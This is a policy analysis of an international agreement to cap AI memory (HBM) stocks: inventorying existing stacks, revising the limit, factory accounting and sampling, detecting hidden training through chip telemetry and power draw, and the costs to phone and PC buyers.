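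*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals, including a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. For the Oxford report, it lists factory inspections, production tracking, a registry of chip locations and restrictions on bandwidth or latency, but no cap on memory. This is weak evidence that the report has no such cap, because the paper's categories are broad and omit the memory condition in MIRI's draft. The paper's own framework expresses thresholds in FLOP or FLOP/s and mentions TPP as an alternative.

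### Loose memory, finished chips and existing stock

The US rule of December 2024 exempts stacks inside finished processors. An international limit shouldn't copy this exemption, because a country could then avoid the limit by packaging its memory before declaring it. Counting each stack once, when a factory makes it, and keeping it in the declared total after a packaging plant mounts it beside a processor would be simpler. DRAM bonded directly to a processor never becomes a separate stack, so the plant that bonds it would have to declare it.

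A limit on new memory alone would favor whoever had bought the most beforehand. Chinese companies bought an estimated 13 million stacks before the US control took effect, and a long treaty negotiation would give every country time to do the same. The limit therefore has to include existing memory, which requires an inventory at the start of the agreement.

MIRI's draft gives countries 120 days to register their covered clusters and requires them to update the register at least every 90 days. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers. Loose HBM stacks aren't chips, and the draft's monitoring of HBM fabrication covers only new stacks. Unless an annex added them, the register would miss existing loose stacks, such as the 2.8 million that Epoch AI estimates Huawei still had at the start of 2026.

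Finished chips are also hard to inventory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. At six stacks each, those 4.5 million chips would contain 27 million stacks. The opening inventory would probably be much less accurate than later counts of new production.

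### Revising the limit

The EU AI Act allows for changes to its training threshold but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, contains no formula for automatic updates. A bandwidth limit would need one more urgently, because developers keep reducing the bytes that a model reads per token. A possible formula is:

new limit = old limit × bytes per token now ÷ bytes per token at the last review

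Reviewers could measure both figures on the most efficient openly available models at a fixed level of ability. If the newer model needs half as many bytes, the limit halves. The parties would still argue about which models are equally able, and a company's unpublished model might be more efficient than any the reviewers can test.

Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change the FLOP thresholds and the cluster size immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto, so a country that benefits from an outdated limit could block any lasting change. A memory agreement could instead have the limit tighten every year by the formula unless both countries agree to keep it unchanged.

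A tighter limit also has to apply to chips already in use. If inspectors could restrict the operating bandwidth of these chips, they could slow them down instead of removing them, but owners must not be able to undo the restriction. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms secure enough to withstand a capable state that fears getting caught.

### Counting at the factory

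SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the world's HBM, so inspectors would have only three companies to visit. Their market shares can shift quickly, though. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 64 to 50 percent and Samsung's rose from 15 to 33 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures that 박 reports. Micron had about 18 percent in 2026.

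Public figures for output in stacks are scarce. The Epoch AI estimates discussed earlier imply about 90 million stacks in 2026. If all three companies earned the same amount per stack, SK Hynix would have made about 45 million, Samsung 30 million and Micron 16 million.

Finding finished chips is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They argue that tracking new chips from the factory is workable even for small quantities, but that finding small quantities of hidden chips is not.

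Each manufacturer would declare how many stacks it finished, scrapped and shipped. Inspectors could then check that:

closing stock = opening stock + finished − scrapped − shipped

They would also compare these numbers with the factory's wafer use. A factory that processes enough wafers for 1.2 million good stacks but declares only 1 million would have to explain the difference.

Packaging plants would declare the stacks they received and the serial numbers of the packages that contain them. License Exception HBM already requires a similar count from some plants. The plants should keep failed packages until inspectors have seen them, so that damaged stacks aren't counted as missing. This step also involves few companies, since TSMC does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips.

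Inspectors at data centers would match the chips to the packaging records and test a sample of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data center as highly feasible within two years. It also recommends cameras inside to check that nobody removes, adds or modifies chips.

The 1987 INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is a precedent for monitoring what leaves a factory. It allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories, where inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray large vehicles as they left. But an HBM stack is the size of a fingernail, so a search of trucks leaving a memory factory would miss a box of stacks. Inspectors there would have to rely on records and on access to the production line.

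### What a 1 percent error hides

Suppose the makers produce ten million stacks a year, every chip uses eight, and the accounts are wrong by 1 percent:

- 10,000,000 × 1 percent = 100,000 stacks
- 100,000 ÷ 8 = 12,500 chips

The missing stacks would be worth $400 million at the broker's price of $4,000 that Reuters reported for HBM3E in China. If the chips were B200s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 25 hours. They would probably draw more than 10 megawatts, so satellites might detect them if they were all in one building, but an owner could divide them among several sites.

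With actual output at about 90 million stacks, a 1% error would leave 900,000 stacks unaccounted for, enough for 112,500 chips at eight stacks each. That error would be tolerable in an agreement meant to slow the growth of a country's AI industry, but too large for one meant to prevent a secret training run.

Honest counting mistakes partly cancel out over time, but deliberate ones add up. A maker that hid 1 percent of ten million stacks every year would have diverted enough for 62,500 chips after five years. Inspectors can look for false records by checking a random sample:

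chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^(number checked)

If 1 percent of all records are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. Inspectors can check fewer if they look where a cheater would hide stacks. Suppose a factory scraps 5 percent of its stacks but declares 6 percent and diverts the difference. One-sixth of the declared scrap is then missing, so asking to see 17 randomly chosen scrapped stacks gives the same 95 percent chance of finding a false record.

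Sampling can't enforce a threshold as low as MIRI's, though. Sixteen chips with eight stacks each use 128 stacks, or one in 78,000 of the stacks made each year in this example. Inspectors would have to check about 234,000 records for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those 128. For clusters that small, an agreement would depend more on other methods, such as rewards for whistleblowers.

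### What weakens the count

New producers are the most obvious problem. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows that CXMT, a Chinese company, increased its share of the whole DRAM market from 4 to 10 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Little of that was HBM, but a company with working DRAM lines can add stacking equipment without building a new factory. By the SemiAnalysis estimate given earlier, 1 percent of CXMT's DRAM capacity could in principle yield a few hundred thousand HBM stacks a year, several times the 1 percent error above. Inspectors would therefore need access to ordinary DRAM factories as well. They could get it if China joined the agreement, but otherwise the count would gradually cover less of the world's supply.

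Owners could also remove memory from one chip and use it in another, as smugglers reportedly already do with HBM packaged beside cheap processors. MIRI's draft treats broken and retired chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and bans salvaging parts without permission. A memory agreement would need the same rule for packages that fail at the factory, since they may contain seven good stacks and one bad one.

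Commercial secrecy is harder to protect through drafting. A company that declares its scrap reveals its yield, which competitors and customers would want to know. TrendForce, a market research firm, lists the three makers' output figures among the contents of its *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026), so outsiders already have estimates, but inspectors would need exact numbers. MIRI's draft forbids inspectors from removing data from a training site. That rule wouldn't work for memory, because matching stacks to packages means combining the records of competing companies. The technical body would have to hold those records, and the companies would have to trust it to keep them secret.

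### Telling training from inference

A limit on a country's total memory applies the same way however the chips are used. Inspectors need to know what the chips are doing only if the agreement treats training and inference differently, as MIRI's draft does.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect hidden training using nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including how much memory a program occupies, how busy the memory is, power use, and traffic between the chip and the rest of the server. They recorded these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including 421 runs of disguised training. Their software also measures how quickly memory use levels off after a program starts and whether power use rises and falls with it.

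The software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. It used all the readings together, so that figure doesn't show how accurate it would be with memory traffic alone. It wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training. In a data center with 100,000 chips doing only permitted work, that would be about 3,000 false alarms, more than inspectors could easily investigate. They could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more training.

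Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent when an opponent who had studied an earlier version of the software used unfamiliar disguises. Disguised training spread over several GPUs was much easier to detect, at 99.6 percent or more, which is encouraging because large training runs need many chips. But the largest tests used eight GPUs, and a frontier training run uses many thousands. The method also requires readings that the owner can't falsify. Rahman and Tajdari specify the protected hardware and software needed for this, but hardware that meets the specification still has to be built.

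Reinforcement learning further blurs the distinction between training and inference. Chips that generate practice answers for training are running ordinary inference, and software that examines one chip at a time would presumably label them that way.

Other researchers measure electricity use from outside the chip, so they don't have to rely on the chip's own readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models training's power use as rising and falling in a regular rhythm, because training repeats the same steps, and decode's as varying irregularly. In its simulations, inference put more power into the monitored frequencies than training did, but the contrast between peaks and background was only about a tenth of training's.

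*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead examines the current supplied to a single GPU in five-second windows. One of its detectors uses no examples of training or evasion, so it doesn't depend on guessing how someone will cheat. The study counts a window as training only if it contains at least one complete weight update, and it excludes windows with partial updates from its detection rates. In the earlier example of Kimi K2, one update took about 16 seconds, so inspectors would need much longer windows for training runs of that size.

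Network traffic inside a data center can help detect training. Rahman and Tajdari's software learned to recognize the exchanges between chips that training large models requires. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables so that they can run models but not train them. This would also slow permitted inference on systems like Huawei's CloudMatrix, which spreads one model over hundreds of chips. Traffic between sites reveals much less. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* calculates that a site in a distributed training run could use less than 40 megabits a second, well below an average American home's download speed, and rates the effectiveness of internet monitoring as very low.

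### Costs to everyone else

Memory was already scarce in 2026. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes the December forecasts of IDC, a market research company. IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027, and PC shipments to 227 million, the fewest since 2005. The average phone price is forecast to rise 28.7 percent in 2026 and another 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682. IDC names demand from AI data centers as the main cause. Supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the available DRAM and flash storage capacity, and IDC expects no relief until the second half of 2028.

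These forecasts have changed a lot. In February, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) wrote for IDC that the phone market would grow 2 percent in 2027, but IDC now predicts a fall of 12.6 percent. Its forecast for 2026 has improved slightly. In August, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) predicted a fall of 16.7 percent in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, and the December forecast is a fall of 14 percent.

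A worldwide cap on HBM production could ease this shortage, because manufacturers could use the wafers for ordinary memory. But AI companies would also look for substitutes, such as LPDDR, the memory used in phones. If Huawei builds the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026, with 128 GB of LPDDR each, they will use as much memory as 12 million phones with 8 GB each. A cap on HBM alone would encourage this substitution, while a cap on total bandwidth that included LPDDR would discourage it.

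A badly drafted penalty is the greatest danger to other buyers. MIRI's draft would halt AI chip production at any facility that inspectors can't monitor, and it counts HBM fabrication as part of that production. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron also make 87 percent of the world's DRAM, according to Counterpoint Research. If a dispute over inspections closed one of their factories, the price of ordinary memory would rise everywhere. Popal and Jeronimo expected phone shipments in 2026 to fall most in the Middle East and Africa, by 20.6 percent, because cheap phones dominate there. No country in that region would have a seat on the initial Executive Council. The halt should therefore apply only to the equipment that turns DRAM dies into stacks.
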